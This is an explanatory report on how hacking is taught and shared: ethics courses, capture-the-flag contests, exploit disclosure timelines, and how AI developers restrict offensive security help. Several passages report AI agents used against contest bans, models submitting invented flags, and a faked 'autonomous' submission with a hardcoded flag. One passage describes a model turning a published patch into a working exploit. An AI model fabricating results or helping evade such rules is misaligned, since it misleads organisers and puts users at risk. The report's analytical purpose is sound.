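If lectures on ethics are not enough, other parts of student life might help. Ronald Pike interviewed 206 security professionals about this. In *The “Ethics” of Teaching Ethical Hacking*, Pike (2013) worries about the students as well as their possible victims. He cites research that found hackers were well aware of how badly a conviction would disrupt their lives, while college students were much less aware.

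Pike asked his interviewees how to keep students out of trouble, without suggesting answers. Four answers each came from at least 80 interviewees (39%): supportive peer groups, competitions, recognition, and challenges that grow with a student's skill. His explanation is mostly social. People tend to do what their group accepts, so a student whose friends take pride in legal hacking has something to lose by breaking the law. Competitions introduce students to employers, and public rankings give them admiration they might otherwise seek from criminals. Students are also less likely to look for illegal challenges if they always have a harder legal one to work on.

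All of this is plausible, but Pike did not test it. He conducted the interviews at conferences where speakers were promoting mutual support and competitions, which he concedes may have influenced the answers. He found no research that directly linked competitions to ethical behaviour, and he points out that criminal hackers have supportive peer groups too. Still, clubs and competitions are cheap and teach useful skills, so a university risks little by adopting them on this evidence, though it would risk more if it relied on them in place of supervision.

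Toktam Ramezanifarkhani, a cybersecurity researcher at Kristiania in Norway, thinks hacking is taught too early. Her paper *Why we should not teach hacking to IT bachelor students* argues that bachelor students lack the technical foundations and maturity for it, and that many will never need it. She notes that medical schools do not teach surgery in the first years. When she asked a group of students how ethical hacking differed from penetration testing, they answered that hacking was cool. She would rather teach the mindset of a tester, who works for an organisation and helps fix the flaws the test reveals.

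Her surgery comparison doesn't necessarily conflict with Ledin's, since he argued for practice and she is arguing about when it should begin. Calgary and Sonoma State both limited their courses to more advanced students. Hynninen taught beginners and saw little cause for alarm, but his reflections are weak evidence of how his students behaved. Her distinction between hackers and penetration testers is harder to apply in a classroom, because testers have to learn the same attacks. Renaming the course would change little unless the teaching also changed, for example by requiring students to obtain written permission, keep to a scope and recommend repairs in every exercise. Those habits are worth teaching at any age, and her argument gives no reason to withhold them until a master's degree.

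### The Cisco academy case

*Malicious Apprentice*, published by the security firm SentinelOne in December 2025, ties two alleged spies, Qiu Daibing and Yu Yang, to Salt Typhoon, a hacking campaign linked to China. The campaign broke into more than 80 telecommunications companies and collected calls and texts, including those of US presidential candidates. Qiu and Yu are co-owners of a company that governments had named in a warning about the campaign. SentinelOne traced them to a 2012 student contest run by the training academy of Cisco, the American maker of network equipment, in which students with those names from Southwest Petroleum University won prizes. Qiu's team came third in China. The academy had taught some of the products that Salt Typhoon later attacked.

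SentinelOne considers the match almost certain, partly because one of the names, Qiu Daibing, is rare. It estimates that about 3,194 people in China have that name, but the frequencies it publishes, 0.27% for the surname and 0.000845% for the given name, imply about 32 in a population of 1.4 billion. The name is uncommon by either figure. Yu Yang is a common name, but the two names appear together again in company and patent records, in the same province and line of work, which is stronger evidence. A LinkedIn profile for a Qiu Daibing also lists the university.

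If that is right, people who learn a product from its maker can go on to attack it, but we can't tell from this case whether the academy made the difference. The two men also had a university education and more than a decade to learn elsewhere, and their prizes suggest unusual talent. SentinelOne found the connection by working backwards from known suspects, which is a poor way to measure risk. Cisco has trained more than 200,000 students in China, most of them "perfectly reputable", according to ITPro's *Researchers claim Salt Typhoon masterminds learned their trade at Cisco Network Academy*. But even a low rate of misuse can do serious harm, because two people can help to compromise 80 companies.

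SentinelOne says the academy is no cause for concern, but suggests that such training may bring more risk than reward as China replaces American equipment with its own. The case does little to support criticism of hacking courses in particular, because the academy taught students to run networks. Screening would probably not have helped. A background check in 2012 would presumably have found two promising students, and a ban on students from China would have turned away some 200,000 others.

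## Why do hacking competitions share techniques openly?

Most hacking competitions are open to strangers, and solutions are published afterwards. A testing firm would lose clients if it let strangers attack their websites and then published the methods that worked. Capture the flag contests can do this because the organisers build the targets themselves, and nobody outside the game depends on those targets.

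### How a CTF works

DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, held its first capture-the-flag (CTF) contest in 1996 (Cary and Benincasa, *Capture the (red) flag*, 2024). Most contests since then have used one of two formats. In a *jeopardy* contest, teams choose from a board of separate puzzles, such as a weak cipher or a website with a flaw, and earn points for each flag they find. In *attack-defence*, every team runs a copy of the same flawed software. Teams steal flags from each other while repairing their own copies, and also earn points for keeping their service running. In a less common format, *king of the hill*, teams submit something like a bot or a patch, and the organisers run the entries against each other repeatedly, awarding points each round (Debono, *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund*, 2026).

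Contest rules work like a penetration tester's scope, except that players accept them by taking part. EverSec's *Competition Rules* (2026), for a US conference, limit players to the targets provided and put the conference network and other attendees' devices off limits. Cloud Village's *CTF Rules* (2026) forbid attacks on the contest platform and disqualify anyone who shares flags. *The Fine Print*, from the software security foundation OWASP, limits players in its DEF CON contest to six applications and bars them from publishing full solutions during the event.

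Organisers rarely check who the players are. CTFtime (2026), the calendar that most teams use, listed DEF CON's online qualifier in May 2026 as open to anyone who registered, and 686 teams took part.

Secrecy is no longer useful once a contest ends, so players publish *write-ups* explaining how they solved each puzzle, and many organisers release their own material. BSidesSF, a contest in San Francisco, publishes its source code and solutions, according to Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026). The organisers of DEF CON's 2021 finals put the game's database and recordings of its network traffic online (Order of the Overflow, *dc ctf 2021 finals*, 2021). KoreLogic (2026), which runs a password-cracking contest, expects its professional teams to share their methods afterwards.

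Debono sees this as the main value of CTFs. A player tries a puzzle, fails, reads someone else's solution and eventually writes solutions for others. In CloudLabs UFSCar's *DEF CON Quals 2026* (2026), a Brazilian team explains a puzzle it could not solve during the event but later solved with help from another team's public solution. The post also criticises the puzzle's design, so the person who set it can learn too.

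### Why the target matters more than the player

Players can publish a write-up of a purpose-built puzzle the same evening because nobody has to repair anything first. A write-up of a flaw in a clinic's live website would expose patients' letters until the clinic fixed the flaw, even if the players had passed background checks.

One Chinese contest suggests that checking whether participants are reliable does not ensure that they attack only systems whose owners have agreed. Students who entered the Zhujian Cup in December 2023 filled in a political background form, signed a secrecy pledge, and promised not to disrupt the target system. They also promised to help delete any data they had taken and any backdoors they had installed. An ordinary CTF has no such data to delete. Cary and Benincasa suspect that the students were attacking a real intelligence target, but acknowledge they have no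 conclusive proof. They found no write-ups by participants, though they found some for almost every other contest they examined. If they are right, students in a contest with unusually strict checks on its players broke into somebody's system without permission.

However, an artificial target protects people only during the contest, because players keep what they learn. Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues (2026) write in *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* that a puzzle is often a real vulnerability that someone found in a product and rebuilt in a closed environment. Players who solve it learn to recognise a type of flaw that recurs in other products.

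Include Security, a firm that tests clients' systems, puts more weight on the differences between CTFs and professional testing. A CTF puzzle is usually small, has an intended solution and confirms success immediately. A penetration tester searches a huge system, has to work out which apparent flaws are real, explains their severity to the client and stays within the agreed scope. Some of these differences, particularly the size of real systems, would also slow down a criminal. But a criminal does not write a report or respect a scope, so CTF practice may prepare people better for crime than for professional testing.

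Both accounts rest on experience, and neither measures how well contest players do against real systems. The students in the United Arab Emirates who apparently tried a classroom attack on their university's switches show that simple techniques can transfer almost unchanged. The artificial target is therefore a good reason to let anyone practise and to publish the answer to a particular puzzle, but a weaker reason to publish a technique that also works on real systems. Whether to publish such a technique depends on how widely known it already is and whether defenders can use the explanation.

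The people who run the practice networks can also learn from them. Integrity Tech, a Chinese company, supplies the networks for at least 26 of the country's recurring contests. US agencies have accused it of hijacking more than 260,000 internet-connected devices. Cary and Benincasa think the contest business probably made its hacking more effective, but they cannot say by how much.

### Contests on real products

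At Pwn2Own, contestants attack products that people use. The demonstration puts nobody's data at risk, but a leaked exploit could endanger every user of the product, so the rules on sharing are much stricter. Each exploit must come with a technical paper, and the details go to the product's maker so that it can prepare a fix. At the May 2026 event, contestants earned almost $1.3 million, and their targets included AI coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex. Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026), written by an employee of the company that runs the event, gives no specifics about the bugs because the disclosure period had not ended.

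*New Red Tape for Chinese Cybersecurity Competitors (Translation)* (Creemers and Triolo, 2018) presents a Chinese government notice from June 2018 that restricts the sharing of flaws found in hacking contests. If a flaw may endanger national security or the public interest, organisers and players must report it to the police, other departments and the maker, and may not publish details without authorisation. The notice also bars anyone at a foreign contest from giving foreigners information about flaws that could endanger China's national security. According to Cary and Benincasa, the policy's effect was broader than its wording, because it stopped Chinese researchers from entering foreign exploit contests. Rules issued in 2021 extended compulsory reporting to industry.

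Under the notice, the maker still hears about the flaw, but so do the police, possibly before a fix exists. A state that spies on people through their phones has a reason to use the flaw in the meantime. The Conversation's *A Chinese hacking competition may have given Beijing new ways to spy* reports an allegation that the Chinese government used an iPhone flaw against Uyghurs before Apple fixed it. A hacker had demonstrated the flaw at the Tianfu Cup, China's main exploit contest. Leaked chats from the Chinese contractor i-Soon mention a request to the Ministry of Public Security for flaws from the same contest. Winnona DeSombre Bernsen, who studied the chats, called the Tianfu Cup a "likely vulnerability feeder system" for the ministry, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

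Lawfare counts only two known cases in which attackers used a flaw shortly after someone had revealed it at a contest or conference. The targets were Uyghurs and Hong Kong democracy groups. There may be more cases, since governments have good reason to hide their use of such flaws. The Tianfu Cup returned in January 2026 under the ministry's own management, according to Briefly's *China Revives Tianfu Cup Hacking Contest Under Increased Secrecy* (2026), and little information about it became public.

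### What AI has done to the contests

At BSidesSF in 2025, only the winning team came close to solving every puzzle. In 2026, sixteen teams solved all of that year's puzzles, because AI agents can now handle most easy and medium ones. Speed decides ties, so a team gains by paying for more agents. Macaulay and colleagues mention a team that reportedly spent about $8,000 on AI models at a single event.

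Kabir, who used to play for one of the top international teams, argues in *The CTF scene is dead* (2026) that the scoreboard no longer measures human skill, which makes it less useful to recruiters and discourages beginners, who used to see themselves climb as they improved. Humans still win some contests, and a team of Anthropic's agents came seventh of 11 in a college cyber defence competition, according to The New York Times' *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026).

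The custom of publishing solutions has made competition puzzles easier for AI models to solve. Macaulay and colleagues point out that models train on write-ups, so a type of puzzle that defeats them tends to stay hard for only a cycle or two before someone explains it and newer models learn from the explanation. Puzzle authors who want to reuse a good idea now have a reason to keep the solution private, which would hurt beginners the most.

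### Ban, separate or allow?

LakeCTF, a contest at the Swiss university EPFL, bans all generative AI, including the autocomplete in a code editor. LakeCTF's *The no-LLM policy* defends a total ban as the only rule that everyone will understand and that will last. A rule that allowed only free models, for example, would weaken as free models improved. The organisers admit that they cannot fully enforce the ban, and trust players to respect it. Luca Di Bartolomeo, who co-founded the contest, told EPFL that players' reactions were surprisingly positive. Kabir supports the principle and compares it to chess, where players train with computers but may not use them during a match. But he doubts that online contests can enforce such a rule.

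RITSEC, a contest at the Rochester Institute of Technology, tried to enforce such a rule. In *ritsec 2026*, sylvie (2026) describes how the organisers asked suspicious teams to explain their solutions, which honest teams did with enthusiasm. The organisers disqualified just over 100 of about 800 teams. Of the 36 entrants ranked in CTFtime's top 50, only eight escaped disqualification. The organisers mainly examined the top of the scoreboard, so they probably missed many others. As far as sylvie could tell, staff at Anthropic and at the Chinese developer Z.ai ran two of the banned teams. Someone at Anthropic acknowledged the complaint and promised new guardrails.

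Most of the disqualified teams had submitted flags that a model had made up. Macaulay and colleagues praise RITSEC for never treating one sign as decisive, but sylvie writes that the organizers disqualified teams for an invented flag before asking them questions. One of about twenty appeals succeeded. Looking for invented flags worked in 2026, but better models may stop making them up.

Other organisers separate players by how they may use AI. UMassCTF (2026) offered the same puzzles in two divisions. Players in the "Old Fashioned" division could ask a chatbot questions but could not hand a puzzle to an agent. The organisers offered no prizes in that division because they feared prizes would attract cheats. Macaulay and colleagues warn that a division without prizes attracts few players, and one of their interviewees had seen this happen. Both concerns are reasonable, and an online contest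 will struggle to address them together. An in-person final can offer prizes and have supervisors watch the players.

Debono would allow AI and change the puzzles. His firm, OtterSec, has committed $100,000 to contests that score teams against each other rather than on whether they find the flag. In his example, teams reverse-engineered a shooting game and wrote bots to beat the other teams' bots. He concedes that he does not know how to do the same for web or cryptography puzzles. OWASP already encourages AI in its contest, and AI Village runs *HalCTF*, a separate event for AI agents.

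Players are less hostile to AI than the angriest essays suggest. *CTFs and AI* (cryptax, 2026) reports that 80% of respondents to a feedback form at the Ph0wn contest held no grudge against AI. But that figure includes the 30% who said they wanted to learn "with or without AI", and people who had already given up on CTFs would not have been there to respond.

Macaulay and colleagues think this argument cannot be settled until organisers decide what a contest is for. They studied published tests of AI models, live contests and online discussions, and interviewed three experienced players and organisers. They propose separate divisions, puzzles that resist AI, monitoring of players' behaviour to flag cases for human review, and a code of conduct under which teams disclose their AI use afterwards. A contest for learners would tend to allow AI, while one that selects a national team would restrict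 it and investigate suspicious results. This advice is sensible and explains why LakeCTF and OWASP can both be right. However, it does not make a ban on AI enforceable online, and nobody has yet tested the whole scheme in a live contest.

### Asking for the working

A flag shows that somebody or something solved the puzzle. Xi, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *AI In Cybersecurity Education*, wanted to know who had done the thinking. They ran AI-assisted contests at CSAW, a student-run security event, and defined three levels of autonomy:

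| Level | Who does the work | Required evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | A person directs the model and runs the tools | Complete conversation logs |
| Autonomous | An agent decides and acts, and people only set it up and watch | The agent's record of its steps, and its code |
| Hybrid | People and agents share the work | Both kinds of record, showing who did what |

The organisers gave no credit for a correct flag unless they could trace how it was found. They rejected eight submissions over the years. In one, a script did the right calculations but then printed a flag that someone had typed into it. In another, a person had given a supposedly autonomous agent the key to the puzzle.

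Hybrid teams solved the most puzzles in 2025, but there were only three of them, and teams chose how much to automate, so stronger teams may have chosen more automation. The logs are more informative about learning. In 29 of 48 conversations, the player left the model to find the flaw and plan the solution, usually in one or two exchanges. Another AI model classified the conversations, and human reviewers agreed with it on 12 of the 15 they checked.

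Logs can also be incomplete, since a team could consult a second model without recording it. Even a complete log does not show whether a player could solve a similar puzzle alone. Xi and colleagues plan to test participants before and after future contests, which would measure that directly.

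## When do researchers publish exploit code, and who benefits?

A researcher who finds a vulnerability in a web browser has to consider everyone who uses the browser, unlike a player who publishes the solution to a contest puzzle. Most researchers now follow coordinated disclosure and often include a proof of concept when they publish the details. Evidence suggests that exploit code helps attackers when it is published before the fix, though the size of the effect is uncertain. In 2026 researchers also began to debate how long to wait before publishing, because AI makes it easier for others to find the same flaw before the maker fixes it.

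### From full disclosure to deadlines

In the 1990s, researchers often announced software flaws on public mailing lists such as Bugtraq, which began in 1993. Some posted a working exploit before the software's maker had a fix. Supporters of full disclosure argued that publicity forced companies to act and let users take precautions. Critics answered that publishing an exploit before a fix gave attackers everything they needed and left users defenceless.

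CERT/CC tried to meet both concerns by telling the software maker about a flaw first and issuing a public advisory later. From 2000, it normally published after 45 days even if the maker had no fix.

For more than a decade, Google's researchers followed a form of coordinated disclosure that let software makers choose when flaws in their products were made public. Many fixes took over six months and some never arrived, according to Project Zero (2019), the Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software. Makers could take their time if they assumed that only they and the finder knew about a flaw, but Google had growing evidence that attackers were finding the same ones. Project Zero, which started in 2014, therefore gave makers 90 days to fix a flaw, then published it whether or not they had finished.

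Apple and Microsoft soon missed deadlines, and Project Zero published the flaws in their software. After this caused controversy, the team added a 14-day grace period for companies with a fix on the way and stopped deadlines from falling on weekends and public holidays, according to MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015).

The deadline seems to have worked. By July 2025, Project Zero had applied it to 2,131 flaws, and makers had fixed 95.5% of them in time. One maker responded 40% faster over seven years, and another released security updates twice as often. But these are Project Zero's own figures, and they don't compare these makers with others that received similar reports without a deadline. The team also acknowledges that some makers handle its reports first, which delays work on reports that carry no deadline. So part of the improvement may have come from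 makers putting Project Zero's flaws ahead of others.

### How the 90+30 timetable worked

Willis (2020) recalls that for its first five years, Project Zero focused mainly on how fast software makers wrote fixes. But a fix protects only the people who install it, so in 2021 the team adopted a timetable called 90+30. The maker had 90 days to release a fix. If it met that deadline, Project Zero waited 30 days after the release before publishing details of the flaw, so that users had time to update.

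The table applies the rules in Project Zero's *90+30 policy* to a flaw that the team reported on 1 March 2026.

| When the maker released a fix | When Project Zero published the details |
|---|---|
| 17 April (day 47) | 17 May (day 77) |
| 23 May (day 83) | 22 June (day 113) |
| 10 June (day 101), within the grace period | 29 June (day 120) |
| No fix by 30 May (day 90), and no grace period | 30 May (day 90) |

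If attackers were already using the flaw, the maker had seven days to fix it instead of 90, with a possible three days' grace. By July 2025, Google had extended deadlines in only 10 of 2,103 cases, including 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors.

Project Zero publishes proof-of-concept code along with its descriptions of flaws, and argues that this gives attackers little help. The code usually covers one step of an attack chain, so an attacker would have to build the other steps and make the full chain reliable. Anyone able to do that could usually find a different flaw or use another public one. Defenders can use the code to test whether a fix works, detect attacks and decide which updates to install first. Project Zero's argument was reasonable while building the missing steps took rare skill. It weakens as AI models learn to do that work, which is why several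 AI developers restrict their models' help with it.

In July 2025 the team began a trial of announcing each report within about a week. Willis says it hoped to shorten the delay between a chip company fixing a flaw in its software and phone makers adding the fix to their own updates, since phone owners remain exposed until then. The notice named the maker, the product, the report date and the deadline, so a phone maker would know to ask the chip company about a fix. It included no technical details or proof of concept.

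Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, liked the extra pressure on makers but worried that a notice that didn't indicate severity could cause unnecessary panic. He added that Google is not neutral, because it benefits when people lose confidence in its competitors' products. A reader replied that half the flaws listed under the trial were in Google's own products, which, if true, means Google was applying the rule to itself as well.

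### Working code in public collections

Once an exploit is public, other people add it to collections. Metasploit, a toolkit released in 2003, contains hundreds of exploits and lets a tester run them all in much the same way. OffSec, the company behind the OSCP certificate, maintains another collection, the Exploit Database. Penetration testers use these collections to show a client that a flaw is real without spending weeks writing an exploit. Commercial toolkits did the same job before Metasploit, but they were expensive. Because Metasploit is free, it is available to criminals too.

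Many exploits appear first on GitHub, a Microsoft-owned website where programmers store and share code. In March 2021, GitHub removed a researcher's proof-of-concept exploit for ProxyLogon, a set of flaws in Microsoft's own email server. Microsoft had disclosed that Chinese hackers were exploiting those flaws. Other researchers widely criticised the removal, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub updates policy to remove exploit* (2021).

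In April 2021, GitHub proposed to forbid "actively harmful content" but welcome "at-rest code" that supports research. SecurityWeek reported that the security community was unhappy with the draft. GitHub revised it after a consultation, and GitHub's *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021) states that the aim is to encourage dual-use research.

The resulting rule, in GitHub's *Active Malware or Exploits*, lets people post exploits for research but forbids using GitHub to directly support unlawful attacks that cause technical harm, such as by delivering malicious programs from it. GitHub takes an exploit down only if attackers have built that code or its repository directly into a campaign, and where possible it contacts the owner about the restriction. Owners can appeal, according to The Daily Swig.

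An exploit can therefore stay on GitHub even while criminals attack the same flaw with other tools. On that reading, the ProxyLogon code could have stayed unless attackers were using the copy on GitHub. Under the rule, GitHub doesn't have to judge each researcher's motives, and researchers can predict what GitHub will do. The rule doesn't stop an attacker who downloads the code once and runs it from somewhere else.

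### What happens after publication

Several groups have tried to measure the effect of publication by recording attacks. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) used *honeypots*, decoy computers with no legitimate users, on which attacks are easy to recognise. They collected traffic to 14 honeypots during nine weeks between November 2002 and December 2003, and searched it for attacks on 328 flaws picked at random from a public database.

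One study compared the attacks on each flaw before and after publication, using flaws that were still secret as a control group. In this simple comparison, publication added 0.74 attacks a day. A regression that controlled for differences between flaws, periods and locations put the increase at only 0.11.

Fixes had a mixed effect on attacks. When a software maker fixed an unpublished flaw, attacks rose, probably because attackers could study the fix to find the flaw. The first attack came after 16 days on average when the announcement included a fix, and after 40 days when it did not. But after the researchers controlled for time, published flaws without a fix attracted the most attacks.

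Attackers used only 44 of the 328 flaws, so a few popular targets could account for much of the result. The study counted attempts rather than damage, and an attempt does no harm to a patched computer. Honeypots also miss attackers who choose their victims individually.

For *Empirical Study of the Impact of Metasploit-Related Attacks*, Ramirez-Silva and Dacier (2007) ran Metasploit's exploits against a decoy at Eurecom, a French research institute, to learn what traces each one left. They then searched for the same traces in four years of records from about 50 honeypot installations in 30 countries. Attacks peaked within about a day of an exploit's release and died away after a day or two. They had expected amateurs to take up each new exploit gradually, as word spread, but concluded that organised groups were watching for new exploits and trying them immediately across the internet.

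Their selection method may have produced part of this pattern. To exclude the many unrelated attacks that leave similar traces, the two researchers mainly kept traffic that peaked within five days of a Metasploit release. This filter would have removed traffic from amateurs who took up an exploit over several weeks. Some attacks also came shortly before the release, so somebody already had the exploit or knew about the flaw. The study is good evidence that some attackers respond to new exploits within a day, but it can't show that most do.

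The largest study, *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7*, came in 2021 from the Cyentia Institute, a research firm, and Kenna Security, which sold software for deciding which flaws to fix first. It covers flaws published from 2017 to 2020 and draws on scans of 13 million computers and other assets at nearly 500 organisations, and on attack records from the security company Fortinet and other sources.

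Exploit code was public for 6.5% of these flaws, attackers exploited 3.7%, and both were true of only 1.3%. Attackers therefore exploited about one in five of the flaws with public code, compared with roughly one in forty of the rest. Among exploited flaws, those with public code had nearly 15 times as much attack activity, across six times as many organisations.

When exploit code came out before the fix, exploitation began 98 days earlier on average, and organisations took an average of 63 days to deal with the flaws, compared with 53 days for the others. Ed Bellis, Kenna's chief technology officer, said the research "should remove any doubt" that practices many people thought beneficial were harming defenders, according to Help Net Security's *When exploit code precedes a patch, attackers gain a massive head start*.

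Some doubt is still reasonable because the 15-fold difference combines the effect of the code with the appeal of the target. A flaw that gives an attacker full control of a popular product attracts both criminals and researchers, so it would see more attacks than an obscure flaw even if nobody published any code. The kind of flaw clearly matters, because attackers made 30 times more use of published exploits that let them run programs on a remote computer. Sometimes the attacks also come first, and the code becomes public before the fix because a security firm has caught criminals using it.

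Published code also makes attacks easier to detect. Security companies use it to write *signatures*, the patterns by which their products recognise an attack, so attacks that would have gone unnoticed appear in the records. Cyentia itself raised this possibility after an earlier volume found a shift of 47 days. In the Cyentia Institute post *I Once Called Vuln Researchers NVPs; Are They MVPs Instead?*, an analyst who in 2010 had called people who publish flaws "Narcissistic Vulnerability Pimps" accepted that the code might only have revealed attacks already under way, in which case its publishers had done defenders a favour.

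Volume 7 tested that idea and found little support for it, since signatures arrived later for flaws with early code. This reasonably answers the argument about detection, but it doesn't account for the appeal of the target. To separate the effect of public code from that of the target's appeal, researchers would need to compare similar flaws in similar products, some with public code and some without.

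Cyentia measured how quickly organisations install fixes, while the debate over full disclosure was mostly about how quickly software makers write them. The slower repairs Cyentia found could therefore be consistent with the 2005 finding by Arora and colleagues that makers released fixes sooner after early disclosure, as supporters of full disclosure would expect. The ten-day gap is also small compared with the differences between makers. Organisations took about 22 days to fix half their Google and Microsoft flaws, but roughly 900 days for Linux and SAP. Fast automatic updates may protect users more than any rule about disclosure.

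This supports withholding exploit code until there is a fix, at least when the finder has no reason to think attackers already have the code. It does not count against telling the public that the flaw exists.

### Why AI strains the timetable

An *embargo* is the period in which the finder of a flaw and the product's maker keep it secret. It protects users only if few other people know about the flaw. Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, argued in May 2026 that people can no longer safely assume so few others know.

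The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* summarises the four assumptions Anand finds behind the 90-day disclosure window: the finder is probably alone, any other finder will take time, the maker has a head start on the fix, and attackers need days or weeks to turn a released fix into an exploit. Anand reported a flaw that let customers of an online shop pay nothing, and learned that he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. He asked how many others had found it and kept quiet. With a language model's help, he also turned a published fix for React, a widely used toolkit for building websites, into a working exploit in 30 minutes, a task that used to take experienced specialists days.

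His third example was Linux. In late April 2026 a team published a flaw called Copy Fail, found with the help of a one-hour AI scan, and Iranian attackers were using it within days. A week later the researcher Hyunwoo Kim and Linux distributors agreed to a five-day embargo on a related flaw, Dirty Frag. Someone else published details within hours, before any distributor had a fix ready. Microsoft confirmed attacks within 24 hours.

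Three cases can't show how often the assumptions fail. The shop's flaw was easy to exploit and might have drawn many reports even without AI. The React exploit could only knock a test application offline, and Anand has more than a decade of experience to draw on when guiding a model. Kim had already submitted repairs in public, so whoever broke the embargo may have learned about the flaw from them rather than finding it independently. That would still be a problem for embargoes, because it would mean that public repairs can reveal a flaw before the embargo ends.

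People who maintain open-source software see far more vulnerability reports than Anand does. Jeremy Stanley coordinates such reports for several large projects. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, posted to the oss-security mailing list on 28 April, Stanley (2026) wrote that it was tempting to assume that others could easily find any flaw found with a language model, and to stop keeping such flaws secret. Stanley also feared that AI companies might train their models on what people typed about secret flaws, and that the models would then reveal those flaws to other users.

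Jacob Bachmeyer replied that maintainers should treat such flaws as already public. Kroah-Hartman (2026), who has worked on the Linux kernel's security team since 2005, wrote that different groups were reporting the same flaw within the few days it took to add a fix. Clemens Lang, from the cryptography team for Red Hat's version of Linux, had seen several groups report the same flaw during an embargo. Tarreau (2026), another kernel developer, wrote that embargoes "now play against security" because users stay exposed while developers wait. Tarreau had started releasing fixes immediately and leaving unnecessary details out of the notes describing each change.

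Yves-Alexis Perez objected that this practice hides security fixes from people who build products from the code, and that they miss some because they cannot examine every change. Kroah-Hartman answered that EU law would require projects to report their security fixes from the end of 2027, which left about 18 months in which Perez would still miss some.

Stanley's projects already limited embargoes to 90 days. In a second message, Stanley explained that the number of reports was causing accidents that broke embargoes early, and that developers were using public AI services to write fixes for flaws that were supposed to be secret. Public reports would also let more volunteers help. Colleagues had defended the existing system by arguing that some AI companies promise business customers not to learn from their data, that new data takes about six months to reach a model, and that searching for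 flaws with AI is slow and expensive.

The first two points address the fear of leaks through training, but they don't explain the duplicates, because two people can ask the same model the same question without any leak. The third point is stronger, since with enough time and money somebody could always have found almost any flaw, but the duplicates show that people are already spending the money. Stanley settled for reminding colleagues to avoid unnecessary embargoes.

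ROI AI (2026), a participant that sells AI security services, doubted that duplicates were common because it had reported about a dozen flaws to one project without hearing that any was a duplicate. It also said that making reports public was careless. Bachmeyer (2026) replied that embargoes have their own drawbacks, which can delay a fix, and suspected that a marketing bot had written the message. Whoever wrote the message, a dozen reports to one project is weak evidence compared with the experience of maintainers, who see everyone's reports.

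The kernel's developers soon changed their rules. In May Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called flaws that AI detects "pretty much by definition not secret", according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing*. Reporters on a private list could not see that others had already reported the same flaw, so the maintainers spent their time sorting duplicates. Torvalds asked people who use AI to include a fix with the report (GamingOnLinux, *Linux head says AI tools are great*, 2026). That month Tarreau (2026, *Documentation*) submitted new guidance that describes which flaws need no private handling and sets minimum requirements for AI-assisted reports. Coopersmith (2026), who works on Oracle's Solaris system, noted that the maintainers of several DNS servers, which translate website names into network addresses, had reached similar views.

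Kernel developers have long preferred to treat security flaws as ordinary bugs and fix them in public, and AI gave them another reason to do so. Their experience is also mostly with flaws that current AI tools find easily. A flaw that took one team months of work might still be worth keeping secret for a while.

The second strain comes after the fix. Kroah-Hartman's slides, *LLMs and the kernel security process*, put the average time before attackers exploit a flaw at 63 days in 2018, 32 in 2020, five in 2024 and minus seven in 2026. The negative figure means the average attack now comes before the fix. Most of the fall happened by 2024, when AI could do much less of this work, so AI cannot be the only cause. If attackers have an exploit before the fix is out, installing updates faster only shortens the period of damage.

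### Project Zero's new deadlines

On 13 November 2026, Project Zero dropped the 30-day wait. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, argues that attackers can now work out a flaw almost as soon as they see the fix, so withholding details mainly gives users a false sense of secrecy. The team now publishes 90 days after its report, whether or not the maker has a fix. It will cut this period to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028.

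Some makers gain from the first step. For the flaw from 1 March, the new 90-day rule would have Project Zero publish on 30 May, regardless of when a fix came out. Users who got a fix on 17 April would have 43 days to install it, up from 30, while those who got one on 23 May would have only seven. Under the 30-day rule, the details would come out on 31 March, more than two weeks before even the faster maker had a fix.

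Project Zero simplified its rule partly because it now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and because it often had to write to a maker repeatedly to agree on whether a repair counted. It will still track repairs, but they no longer affect the publication date, and it has dropped the grace period. It keeps exceptions for flaws under active attack, flaws that are already public and makers who want earlier publication. It may also still give extra time for rare hardware flaws like Spectre.

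The vendors consulted feared that cutting the disclosure deadline immediately would reveal unfixed flaws to attackers while companies were still improving their processes. They also warned that staff would fix Project Zero's flaws before more serious ones, and that a company with no hope of meeting the deadline might stop trying. Silvanovich's gradual schedule mainly addresses the concerns about unfixed flaws and companies giving up. Staff could neglect more serious flaws even more as the deadline shortens, unless other researchers set similar deadlines and vendors go back to ranking flaws by the harm they could do.

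The 30-day rule will probably lead to more publication before a fix is available, which Cyentia linked to attacks starting sooner. But Cyentia studied flaws from 2017 to 2020, when an attacker without public code usually had to write the exploit by hand. If attackers can now use AI to find the flaw and write the exploit, Project Zero helps them less by publishing early. Early publication would still hurt users of products whose makers are slow to release fixes if some attackers relied on the published details. Silvanovich accepts that delaying publication has some short-term benefit, which is why the 30-day rule doesn't take effect until 2028.

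## What do AI developers allow, block and reserve for vetted users?

An AI developer can answer the same request differently for different people, whereas a researcher who publishes exploit code gives it to everyone. Anthropic and OpenAI help everyone with routine defence, block much offensive work by default, and relax those blocks for users whose identity and work they have checked. Google picks the partners who may use its specialised security models. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) calls this strategy "selective access". Makers of open-weight models can't use it, because they don't control who runs a model after someone downloads it.

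### Usage policy, classifier and refusal

Suppose a clinic hires a tester to check the flaw that exposes its patients' letters, and the tester asks an AI model for a proof of concept. The developer's usage policy sets out what customers may do, and the developer warns or suspends people who break it. Even if the policy allows the request, a safeguard classifier may block it, and if the classifier doesn't, the model may still refuse.

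These layers often differ in what they allow. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* permits security testing with the system owner's authorisation, so the clinic's tester has broken no rule. But Anthropic also runs classifiers on Claude Fable 5, which it released to the public in June 2026, and intends them to block penetration testing and exploit writing even when the owner has agreed. The policy states that being blocked does not in itself mean a user has violated it.

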